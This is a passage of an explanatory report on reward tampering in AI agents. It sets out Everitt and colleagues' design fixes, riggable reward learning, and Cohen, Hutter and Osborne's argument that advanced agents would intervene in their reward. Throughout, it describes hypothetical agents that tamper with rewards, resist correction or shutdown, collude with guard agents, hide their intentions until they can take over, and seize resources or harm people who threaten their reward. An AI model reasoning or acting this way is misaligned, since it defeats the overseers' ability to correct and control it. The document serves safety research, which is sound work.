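Whether the agent gains by tampering also depends on how much time it has. Suppose the honest plan earns 1 reward per step starting at step 5, and the tampering plan earns 3 per step starting at step 15. Over an episode of m steps, the honest plan earns m − 4 and the tampering plan earns 3 × (m − 14). They tie at 19 steps, and tampering earns more in longer episodes. After 100 steps, the honest plan has earned 96 and the tampering plan 258.

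In the diagram of this game, the state Sₜ covers the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds, and Θₜ stands for the two parameters. Both have arrows into the reward Rₜ. The agent's first action A₁ can affect R₂ along two paths, through S₂ by moving diamonds or through Θ₂ by changing the parameters.

Everitt and colleagues call this second path reward function tampering. The reward function is the rule that turns a situation into a reward, so in the reward chain it belongs to the grader. In one of their hypothetical cases, a program that manages a company's computers notices a variable in memory that matches its reward almost perfectly. It discovers that changing this variable can raise the reward far beyond the normal range, and then begins to encrypt the system so that nobody can lower the reward again.

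An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with only its inputs, for example by gluing a picture in front of a camera. A designer can remove the motive for one kind of tampering and leave the motive for the other, so each needs its own remedy.

### Judging futures by the current reward function

Designers can lock away or encrypt the reward function to prevent tampering, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may get around most defenses. They would prefer an agent that has no reason to tamper.

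A standard agent at time t chooses the policy π that gives the highest expected total reward up to the last step m:

standard: E[ Σᵢ R(Sᵢ; Θᵢ) | π ], summed over i = t + 1, …, m

It scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force at that time. Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an alternative, which they call current-RF optimization (RF for reward function):

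current-RF: E[ Σᵢ R(Sᵢ; Θₜ) | π ], summed over i = t + 1, …, m

The only difference is the subscript on Θ, which means the agent now scores every future state by the current reward function. The table gives the reward per step that each agent would predict for three plans in the grid.

| Plan | Standard agent | Current-RF agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock parameter, then deliver only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
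| Flip the rock parameter, then deliver everything | 3 | −1 |

The current-RF agent might be better off if today's reward function were more generous, but it can't change that function because its actions affect only the future.

To plan this way, the agent must be able to run the reward function on states it has only imagined. This is easy enough when the function is a computer program and the agent knows which part of the world holds its parameters. It is harder when the reward comes from a person's reaction.

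*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with a similar grid, in which the agent can push words around to rewrite the rule about what earns reward. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learned to change the rule and collect rocks, which were more plentiful. A current-RF agent did not tamper. It earned less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds. The experimenters had helped it a good deal by training it to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it would get into the goal area. The rule currently on display then determined which of the two it maximized. The result shows that the principle can work in a learning system when designers can build in the separation between the task and the rule for scoring it.

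A standard agent optimizes the last link in the reward chain, the number it will actually receive. A current-RF agent optimizes for what the current grader would score highly. A current-RF coding agent would gain nothing by rewriting the test file or overwriting the reward register, because it judges its plans by the tests as they are now. But if those tests cover only a few inputs, it would still gain from a patch that handles only those inputs. Current-RF optimization therefore removes a motive for tampering but does not reduce reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify a good reward function.

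The other problem arises when the designers want to change the reward function. An agent that follows whichever reward function is current may work against itself. If the function rewards rocks until noon and only diamonds afterwards, the agent will spend the morning bringing rocks in and the afternoon taking them out. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways to handle this.

An agent can foresee that tomorrow's reward function will guide tomorrow's actions, and that these actions will affect how well the outcome scores under today's function. In the diagram, a path runs from A₁ to Θ₂, then through the second action A₂ and the state S₃ to the reward under today's function. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its reward function from changing. This helps protect against accidents and hackers, but the agent may also resist designers who want to correct a mistake. Stephen Omohundro argued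 in 2008 that agents in general have an incentive to preserve their goals.

Alternatively, the agent can ignore the coming change and plan as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function. The later function then doesn't affect the plan, so the analyst can delete the dotted arrow from Θ₂ to A₂. Without this arrow, no path runs through Θ₂ to the agent's utility, so the agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function or to stop the designers from changing it.

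Such an agent is indifferent to correction, which can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to change its reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. An indifferent agent is also unlikely to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

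This agent also plans on the false belief that its later actions will follow its current reward function, when they will follow whichever function is in force at the time. Designers would have to keep it from learning the truth. Everitt and colleagues point out that the choice of learning algorithm may affect whether an agent accounts for changes to its reward function. Some algorithms, such as SARSA, estimate the value of the action the agent will actually take next, so they take changes into account. Others, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of the best next action according to the current function, so they ignore changes.

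The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or programs can read the function and respond to it, the agent has a new reason to change it. For example, someone might offer a better contract to an agent that visibly values keeping its promises.

### Judging by the believed state

Current-RF optimization does not help against input tampering, because such tampering leaves the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues show this with another version of the grid, in which the agent can see only four nearby squares. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays in the same place in that view as the agent moves. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. The grid has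 only one real diamond, but the agent can get more reward by filling its view with four fake ones and then walking to the goal area.

Let Θᴼₜ describe how the camera turns the state into an observation Oₜ. The tampering path runs from the agent's action A₁ to Θᴼ₂, then to O₂ and the reward. An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason not to tamper, because fake diamonds make it harder to see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent loses this reason.

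A simple fix in principle is to give the reward function access to the full record of actions and observations, and have it reward the agent only for following one approved course of action. In this grid, that course is a step up, some steps to the right and then a stop. But a designer who knew the right course of action could program the agent to follow it and would not need a reward function.

A more practical proposal comes from Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2012 that an agent should have a model-based utility function. This function assigns value to the state of the world as the agent's own internal model represents it, where a standard agent's value depends on what its sensors report. Everitt and colleagues build the idea into their framework as a belief-based reward. Let Bᵢ be the agent's belief state at time i, a summary of everything it has seen and done that helps it predict what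 comes next. Combined with current-RF optimization, the rule is to choose the policy that maximizes

E[ Σᵢ R(Bᵢ; Θₜ) | π ], summed over i = t + 1, …, m

where the agent uses its current predictive model to work out what it would believe. An agent with this rule gains nothing from fake diamonds. It knows it put them there, so it predicts that its view will be full of diamonds and that it will nonetheless believe the goal area to be empty. Its predictive model has a reason to keep track of the real diamond, because the agent can clear its vision later and see where the diamond is.

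Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to the distal reading, since the agent optimizes the outcome as it believes it to be. One drawback is that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs, which is hard in a neural network because each belief is a long list of numbers with no record of what they mean. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can seek out those beliefs, which would be a form of reward hacking.

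The agent's beliefs must also include the relevant facts. If the agent could never observe anything that reveals whether the task was done, its model need not include that fact. An accounting agent that never hears about the exported tables again might have no definite belief about whether the last row is there.

Learning adds another complication because it can change how an agent's predictive model represents the same belief. The model might represent 90% confidence that the goal area contains a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) at first and as (0.1, 0.9) later. A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. An agent that takes such changes into account has a reason to stop its model from changing, unless the reward function changes to match. An agent that ignores them lacks this reason, again assuming that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

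Hibbard's page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, responds to the worry that this kind of agent needs an accurate model. It argues that an agent with a bad model will run into much simpler trouble than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair for errors that would soon hurt the agent, but weaker for errors about whether a user is satisfied, which an agent could make for a long time without coming to harm.

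### Learning the utility function from reward

Hibbard's agents need a designer to specify the value of each state of the world. This is feasible for chess, where the designer can give winning positions a value of 1 and losing ones −1, but much harder for an aim such as making people happy. Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in 2011 to get around this problem. A value learner assumes there is a true utility function u*, which it doesn't know. It tries to learn u* from its observations and to bring about states with high utility under u*.

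Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to an agent that learns from an ordinary reward signal. They start by comparing the formulas for two simpler agents, each of which takes one action a and ends up in a state s with a reward r:

reinforcement-learning agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, summed over s and r

utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s), summed over s

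B stands for the agent's beliefs about what will happen. The reward r does not appear in the utility agent's formula, so the agent gains nothing from a false reading. A reinforcement-learning chess player would rewire its sensor to report a win, while a utility agent would try to win the game.

Value reinforcement learning adds a second set of beliefs, C(u), about which utility function is the true one. The agent treats reward as evidence, so if it gets a reward of 1 in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s some other value. But telling this agent to maximize expected utility is not enough, because Everitt and Hutter prove that its formula then gives the same result as the reinforcement-learning agent's. After any reading r in state s, the agent is convinced that s is worth r, so it would take a reading of 1 from a rewired sensor as proof that rewiring the sensor was good.

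The proposed remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. B(r | s) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing reward r in state s, given everything it knows about its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability it assigns to s truly being worth r. The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

In the chess example, suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which states are good. It then gives a probability of 1/3 to any particular state being worth 1, but it is certain that a rewired sensor would read 1. Because these probabilities differ, the rule forbids the rewiring, even though the agent has no list of actions that count as tampering.

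Under this rule, the agent's formula becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u

The reward no longer appears in what the agent maximizes, as was the case for the utility agent. The agent can still learn from reward, but it can't expect any action to move its beliefs about u* in a particular direction. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break this rule.

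An agent of this kind optimizes the outcome according to its current beliefs about what is valuable. The main drawback is that designers must supply a C(u) that agrees with B in every state where the sensors are working, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. They analyze only a single action followed by a single reward. They also assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, which excludes accidents such as a robot's reward sensor short-circuiting in the shower.

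Abram Demski describes the underlying task as finding a stable pointer to value. Designers who can't write down what people value may still be able to make the agent refer to it, but the agent must not end up referring to the evidence of what people value instead.

### Rigging the lesson

Many agents get their reward function from feedback that arrives while they work, so they can tamper with the function indirectly by influencing the feedback. Everitt and colleagues analyze a small version of rocks and diamonds with an expert, who truthfully reports what the user wants, and a fool, who always answers "rocks". The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. The agent has two actions left. An attempt to find a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while an attempt to find a rock always succeeds. A find earns a reward of 1 if it matches the latest feedback and 0 otherwise.

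Looking for diamonds twice gives an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while asking the fool and then picking up a rock gives a certain reward of 1. A standard reward-maximizing agent therefore asks the fool. But an agent that judges both plans by the feedback it has now assigns a value of 0 to asking the fool and picking up a rock, so it looks for diamonds.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalize the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10 and success as a doctor gives 1, because the banking goal is easier to satisfy. Whether the child can manipulate the learning process depends on what it believes its parents would say.

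| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

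A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it can expect to learn. In the bottom row, the child determines its own goal by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues also mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and gets reward when the user enters the right one, which gives it a motive to tell the user the password.

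A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child has to pay 2 to reach its mother but can ask its father for free. Asking the mother leaves a banker with 8 instead of 10 and a doctor with −1 instead of 1, so it is worse for either career. The child still asks its mother, because it expects to get 8 as a banker if it asks her and only 1 as a doctor if it asks its father. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learning in general can make agents accept guaranteed losses of this kind.

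An unriggable process prevents an agent from steering its reward function on average, but the agent can still gain by tampering. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its color wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, whether or not it swaps. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

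Designers would want an uninfluenceable process, in which the agent's questions only reveal a fact that was already settled. The child in the top row of the table has such a process, because both parents give the same answer and asking either one tells the child which world it lives in. In the middle row, if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides its career rather than revealing a settled fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one.

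They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Whatever the agent actually does, it uses the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy. A child that adopts the answer its father would have given gains nothing by asking its mother. Everitt and colleagues include this method among their design principles, along with another in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed but hidden intended reward function. In the game with the fool, the first method makes the agent look for diamonds if the fixed policy never visits the fool, and the second does so if the agent knows the fool's answers carry no information.

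Such an agent optimizes the outcome that the feedback was about. But designers have to pick a safe policy, or specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, including when they are mistaken or someone is manipulating them. The agent also needs more computation, because it has to keep working out what it would have learned or what it would infer later. If the specification is wrong, the agent will pursue a mistaken version of what people want.

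### Planners and trained networks

All these results assume that the agent maximizes a stated quantity, and they show whether tampering would increase it. The assumption holds for a planner because the designer wrote the quantity into the program. It may not hold for a network trained by policy gradients, since reward can cause the updates without becoming the network's goal.

Everitt and colleagues study incentives because they expect them to indicate how an agent will behave as its capabilities grow without limit. They note that real behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and the random numbers used to start training. In their diagrams, they also assume that the agent understands the general structure of its situation, including where its reward comes from. A coding agent that never sees its reward might not have worked this out.

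The result that a standard reward-maximizing agent may gain by tampering therefore does not imply that a language model will tamper, even if developers trained it with standard reinforcement learning. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* makes the more limited claim that a learning agent that can predict the effects of tampering can learn that tampering brings more reward, and adapt. To predict whether a particular model will tamper, we would also need to know whether it ever tampered or considered tampering during training, and what training then strengthened. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne instead assume an advanced agent that has to find out what its reward depends on.

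The same gap weakens the reassuring results. Developers could score every training episode with a protected copy of the current reward function, and the network might still come to value the stored number, because the two scores would match in every episode. Training methods such as decoupled approval try to apply some of these design principles to learning systems, but a proof about a planner's formula doesn't establish which goal a network will learn. A network that came to plan for a high stored number would gain by overwriting it, while one that came to plan for working programs would gain nothing by doing so unless it needed a high score for some further purpose.

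## Why might experimenting favor the proximal reading?

An agent that can't tell from its past rewards which link matters could deliberately break the chain and see how its reward changes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such experiments would draw a sufficiently advanced agent to the proximal reading. They analyze an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never separate the reward signal from whatever people meant the signal to report. Suppose people send a high reward because something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

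Michael Cohen explains the reasoning step by step in a long interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He presents the argument as conditional on six assumptions, so anyone who doubts the conclusion should be able to say which assumption they doubt.

### The box and the camera

Cohen's thought experiment sets aside the problem that people's reports of how things are going may be wrong. Suppose a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers want an AI agent to raise this number. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the computer gives the result to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn how its actions affect the reward.

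Without the camera, something else would have to do its job. If the developers wanted the agent to raise national income, they could send it economic data over the internet, and the network connection would take the camera's place. Cohen also doubts that they could avoid the problem by typing "make the world better" into the computer. He has seen no convincing proposal for turning a string of text into a program that chooses actions to carry out the instruction, though he doesn't claim that this is impossible. Language models now follow written instructions fairly well, but developers use rewards to train them to do this, so this approach involves a reward chain too.

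Because the camera has always shown the number on the box, two hypotheses fit the agent's past rewards equally well. On what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while on the proximal model it equals the number in the camera's image. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had described the same ambiguity with a human operator in place of the box. The agent in that paper might expect the reward that the operator gives or the reward that the computer has stored.

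Cohen uses "reward" for whatever the agent is trying to maximize. He thinks that saying a chess program believes reward comes from winning means the same thing as saying it wants to win. So in his terms, an agent that settles on the proximal model has a proximal goal. The next section covers the dispute over whether a trained agent's goals follow its beliefs about reward.

### The six assumptions

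The table gives the assumptions as Cohen explains them in the interview, and the part of the argument that each one supports.

| | Assumption | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person does | choice of reading |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | choice of reading |
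| 3 | Before any test, it does not find the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one | choice of reading |
| 4 | Testing the two models costs it relatively little | choice of reading |
| 5 | With a rich enough set of actions, taking over the world is probably possible, and the agent would probably find a way | dangerous consequence |
| 6 | The agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win | dangerous consequence |

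Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses by imagining an agent that plays a series of video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each new game guessing what earns reward and testing its guesses. He thinks some difficult and valuable real-world work is similar, because the worker has to find out along the way what would count as success. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the research, he adds that if people can think of possible ways actions lead to rewards, a very advanced agent should be able to as well.

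Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational planners, whether developers design them or find them by searching through many policies. But he does not think this is inevitable, because he has designed an agent that violates the assumption of rational planning.

Whether the assumption about plausibility holds depends heavily on the agent's work. The hypothesis that reward depends on a camera's image is elaborate for an agent that otherwise needs to know nothing about cameras or computers. An agent that does many kinds of tasks in the world has to understand such equipment anyway, so the hypothesis adds little to what it already has to represent.

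### Paper in front of the camera

Suppose the box shows 0.7. The agent writes a 1 on a sheet of paper and holds it between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.7, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The computer passes on whatever number appears in the image, so the reward is 1 and the distal model is wrong.

No test of these two models could have the opposite result. The reward would have to follow the number on the box while the camera's image showed a different number, but the box affects the reward only through the camera. If the agent improves the world and the number on the box changes to 0.8, the image changes too, and both models predict the new reward correctly. The agent can therefore tell the models apart only by making the two numbers differ, and then it will find that its reward follows the image.

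A deliberate test also provides evidence much faster than random grading errors do. Suppose the agent starts out 95% confident in a distal model that allows a 2% chance of error, as in the earlier calculation about graders. This model gives the result of the paper test a probability of at most 0.02, while the proximal model gives it a probability of 1. If errors are independent, each test multiplies the odds favoring the proximal model by at least 50. By this report's arithmetic, the agent would be about 72% confident in the proximal model after one test and more than 99% confident after two.

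The agent could keep the distal model by adding an exception, so that reward follows the box unless something blocks the camera. The amended model, like the proximal one, predicts a reward of 1 when the paper is in place, so an agent that maximizes predicted reward will use the paper under either model. But an agent that treats reward only as evidence could dismiss the 1 as a false reading.

The University of Oxford summary gives an example without a magic box. An agent gets reward when its camera detects a human smile, and it tests the proximal model by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera's sensor. The summary compares the result to heroin addiction, except that the photograph doesn't impair the agent's thinking, so the agent can still plan well and may eliminate anyone who might take the photograph away.

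Cohen thinks a similar problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets no reward and instead infers people's goals from records of what they do. The agent could conclude that people acted to bring about things they care about (the distal model) or that they acted to make human-like actions appear in its input (the proximal model). The proximal model also fits the records, because everything the agent saw people do reliably had that effect. An agent that adopted it would take control of the machine to make sure that human-like actions kept appearing in its input. Cohen allows that an inverse reinforcement learning agent might find the proximal model less plausible from the start than a reward-trained agent would.

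### When a test is worth its cost

Information is worth something to a planner only if it might change what the planner does. If the test supports the distal model, the agent goes back to work as before. If it supports the proximal model, the agent can leave the paper in place and collect more reward on every remaining step. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step from exploiting it, and N the number of steps the agent cares about. The expected gain from a conclusive test is

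expected gain = p × g × N

The following numbers are this report's own. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7 per step, so a paper showing 1 would add 0.3, and that the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 5%. Suppose also that running the test means giving up one step's reward, or 0.7.

| Steps the agent cares about | Expected gain | Cost | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 150 | 0.7 | yes |
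| 5 | 0.05 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.075 | 0.7 | no |

The agent breaks even at about 47 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it would run the test even if it gave the proximal model a probability of only 1 in 4,000. The delusion box in the previous section required far more confidence because the agent had to choose between using it permanently and leaving it alone. An agent that expected an honest reward of 0.7 might hold off until it was about 77% sure the box was real. If a trial sacrifices little reward, an agent can act on a mere suspicion and go back to work if the suspicion is wrong.

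The result depends on how much reward the agent might lose by running the test. If the operators noticed the paper and switched the agent off, it would lose about 7,000 in future reward. A 3% chance of this means an expected loss of 210, which is more than the expected gain of 150. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually come up with an experiment that sacrifices little reward. In this example, it would have to be an experiment that people are unlikely to notice or mind.

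### From the camera to the memory cell

The paper test rules out the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box, but the reward could still be the signal at any link between the camera and the agent. As Cohen points out, the agent could suppose that its reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the image, or the value in a certain memory cell. The table shows the reward that each hypothesis predicts when the box shows 0.7 and the agent interferes at different points.

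| What the agent does | Box | Camera image | Wire | Memory cell | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Puts a paper showing 1 in front of the camera | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends a false 1 down the wire | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes a 1 into the memory cell | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Each interference refutes all the hypotheses about links further out and none about links further in, so an agent that ran every test would be left with the hypothesis about the memory cell. This seems to make the argument less alarming. One of the podcast's hosts asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't just change a line of code or a value in memory and leave everyone alone, since that is surely easier than taking over the world.

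Cohen replied that changing the memory cell would not be enough by itself. An agent that set the cell to its maximum would still expect people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. People could still intervene under every hypothesis consistent with the agent's experience, so none predicts nearly maximal long-run reward from the change alone. To get that reward, the agent would also have to keep people from resetting the cell, switching off the computer or running another program on it.

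The agent also has less reason to experiment as things go better. Cohen argues that once the agent is almost certain of receiving the maximum reward forever, opening up the computer to try something new is a poor idea, because it might break something it needs. The formula for the value of a test gives the same result. When the paper is in place and everything behind it works, the agent already gets a reward of 1 per step, so g is zero and the agent would gain nothing by learning whether the wire or the memory cell is the true source. It might therefore never settle on a single link, and it would have reason to protect the whole channel, from the paper through the camera and the wire to the computer, because a failure anywhere along it could reduce the reward.

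The hosts also asked whether an agent able to edit its own code might repair itself to care about the number on the box again. Cohen thinks the agent would see no benefit in this. An agent judges an action by the reward it expects, and an edit that made it abandon hypotheses that its observations had not ruled out might lose it a lot of reward.

### From protecting the channel to taking over

Disaster follows only when the two remaining assumptions are combined with the fact that a reward-maximizer has no natural stopping point. People usually regard using energy as a drawback, but Cohen sees no clear way to build that attitude into an agent. If the agent can raise the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so. It would defend its camera against a comet, for example. According to the University of Oxford summary, it could always use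 more energy to make its sensors more secure, and it would eventually leave people without the energy to grow food. People would resist, and the assumption about games implies that they would probably lose.

This conclusion depends on the proximal model. An agent convinced that its reward depends on the magic box might also seek power to make sure the world goes well, because the box shows a high number only if the world is good. If the reward instead comes from a person who reports how satisfied they are, taking over the world is risky on the distal model because the person might not be satisfied with it. On the proximal model, the person's opinion matters only because it might lead them to interfere with the signal.

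Cohen doubts that weaker agents would cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent that can't take over the world does anything that looks bad, people will shut it down, so visible tampering is a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. This argument assumes that the weaker agent also plans carefully and knows how people would react.

He also doubts that other AI agents would work as guards. Guards that are advanced reward-maximizers would intervene in their own rewards if they could. A more capable agent could offer them all maximal reward forever if they agreed not to interfere, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Two agents of similar ability could also cooperate, because a comet defense protects both. When a host suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting another, Cohen called the arrangement unstable because any advantage, such as winning people's trust, could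 decide the contest.

### Chess, short horizons and a button for false rewards

Cohen's exceptions are cases in which at least one of the assumptions fails. A chess program is an exception because it would find the distal model far more plausible. The distal model is simply "I get reward when I win". Under the proximal model, the program is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it evaluates the game as won. It is also hard to see how the program could test the proximal model by playing chess moves. In the numerical example, a program that gave the proximal model a probability of one in a billion would need to care about more than two billion steps before the test was worth 0.7.

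The argument also weakens for agents with short horizons, which Cohen calls myopic. An experiment takes up more of the time such an agent cares about and leaves less time to benefit from the results. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would try to take over the world. But he warns that the agent might tamper with the clock that ends the hour, so developers should ask how long that would take, as well as how long it would take to gain control of the world.

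The 2021 paper describes a physically isolated agent with a short horizon. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and gives it rewards. It can learn from all its previous episodes, but it cares only about reward in the current one, which ends before the operator can open the door. By the time its advice could affect the outside world, the operator has already given all the rewards the agent cares about.

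The proximal reading may leave a gap in this design. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate". The agent might consider whether it could trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts something that later changes the stored rewards. If the agent believed its reward was the stored number, events after the episode could matter to it again.

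The proposed remedy changes the agent's prior. The agent's hypotheses are simple computer programs with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Simulating the outside world takes a lot of memory, so the prior favors hypotheses in which that world is effectively frozen during an episode, and the agent sees no benefit in influencing a frozen world. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would probably favor these hypotheses eventually. Their proof relies on a further assumption, for which they offer some empirical support, and the agent would need far too much computation for anyone to build it. The design still shows that developers could in principle use the prior to address an ambiguity that the observations don't resolve.

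One of the podcast's hosts proposed a simpler method. Developers could put paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count, for instance by pressing a button that marks a reward as false. Cohen objected that the button is also part of the physical process. The proximal model can predict that reward equals the number in the image unless someone presses the button, and can predict whatever fits the data when someone does. The proximal model therefore still fits these examples, though it becomes a little more complicated while the distal model stays the same.

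Cohen doesn't dismiss the idea, because enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to ignore the proximal model altogether. In the numerical example, an agent that cares about 10,000 steps will skip the test if its prior counts against the proximal model by a little over 12 bits, a factor of about 4,300. Each doubling of the horizon requires one more bit, so about 59 bits would be enough for 10¹⁸ steps. These are not large differences in description length. But a test that sacrificed less reward would require more bits, and nobody knows how to measure such a difference inside a neural network. The protection could also disappear by accident. If a piece of paper blew in front of the camera when nobody was at the button, the agent would get the result of the experiment without running it.

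Another of Cohen's designs is a pessimistic agent, which considers many plausible hypotheses about the world and judges each plan by the hypothesis that predicts the least reward for it. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place. If it considers enough hypotheses, at least one will predict a poor result for any radically new action. Covering the camera might be such an action, in which case the agent would leave the camera alone even if the test had a high expected value.

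### Reaching the conclusion without a test

In Cohen's version, the agent discovers the proximal model by tampering a little. In a paper that Cohen co-wrote, Bengio and colleagues apply the argument to an agent that people watch too closely during training for it to tamper at all. They suggest that the agent could still reason about tampering later and reinterpret its past rewards as products of the mechanism that delivered them. They compare it to a bear cub that learns to do tricks for fish. Once the cub is a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

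They classify reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations. In the usual examples, the agent has misunderstood something. They mention a video-game agent that always found a coin at the end of a level during training, and kept running to the end after the experimenters moved the coin. They argue that an agent that tampers with its reward has instead understood its situation correctly, and that tampering is the only rational solution for an agent that takes maximizing reward seriously.

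Past rewards alone can't support this conclusion, so an agent that doesn't run the experiment needs general knowledge instead. If it knows how developers implement reinforcement learning, it can predict what would happen if someone overwrote the stored reward, just as an engineer can predict the result of the paper test without a sheet of paper. The agent can make this prediction without taking any action, so close supervision during training doesn't prevent it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would require an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning, but they point out that AI companies are deliberately trying to make their systems better at AI research.

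Bengio and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the claim that, under "mild assumptions", the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one that tampers. The assumptions are stronger than "mild" suggests, because they fail for a chess program and for an agent with a short horizon. Like the results about planners, the claim is about which policy would earn the most reward, not which one training would produce. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the agent is already motivated by reward when it works out where its reward comes from, just as the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it.

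If the agent does have this motive, they expect it to be patient. People would shut it down if they caught it tampering too early, so it would wait and hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control. Until then, it might not pursue ordinary reward except to avoid suspicion.

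## Where could the experimentation argument fail?

Critics of the experimentation argument doubt that a reward-trained agent has to want reward the way the bear in Bengio and colleagues' comparison wants fish. The bear wants fish before it works out how to take them. Some critics also doubt that the argument applies to language models at all. Cohen has answered several of these objections on the podcast and in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong.

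### Knowing where reward comes from without wanting it

One critic on LessWrong accepted Cohen's assumption that an advanced agent forms good hypotheses about the source of its reward. But the assumption concerns what the agent knows, and the argument also needs a claim about what the agent wants. The critic gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced, and that taking them would change what he wants. He declines them because he cares about other things, such as seeing people smile, and wants to keep caring about them.

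Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward can shape a network without becoming its goal. If he is right, a trained network could understand its reward chain perfectly and still have a goal about working programs.

The critic adds that competent agents protect their present goals. They learn from experience how to get what they want, but what they want for its own sake stays the same. In this respect the monk resembles a current-RF planner, which scores every future by its current reward function. He judges a future as an addict by his present values, so the satisfaction he would feel as an addict doesn't count in its favor.

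Cohen first replies by clarifying his wording. He assumes that the agent *will*, not just could, form hypotheses about how its environment works, including whatever process hands out the reward. He regrets not making it clearer that this means the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from. But the monk does that too, so this reply doesn't answer the objection.

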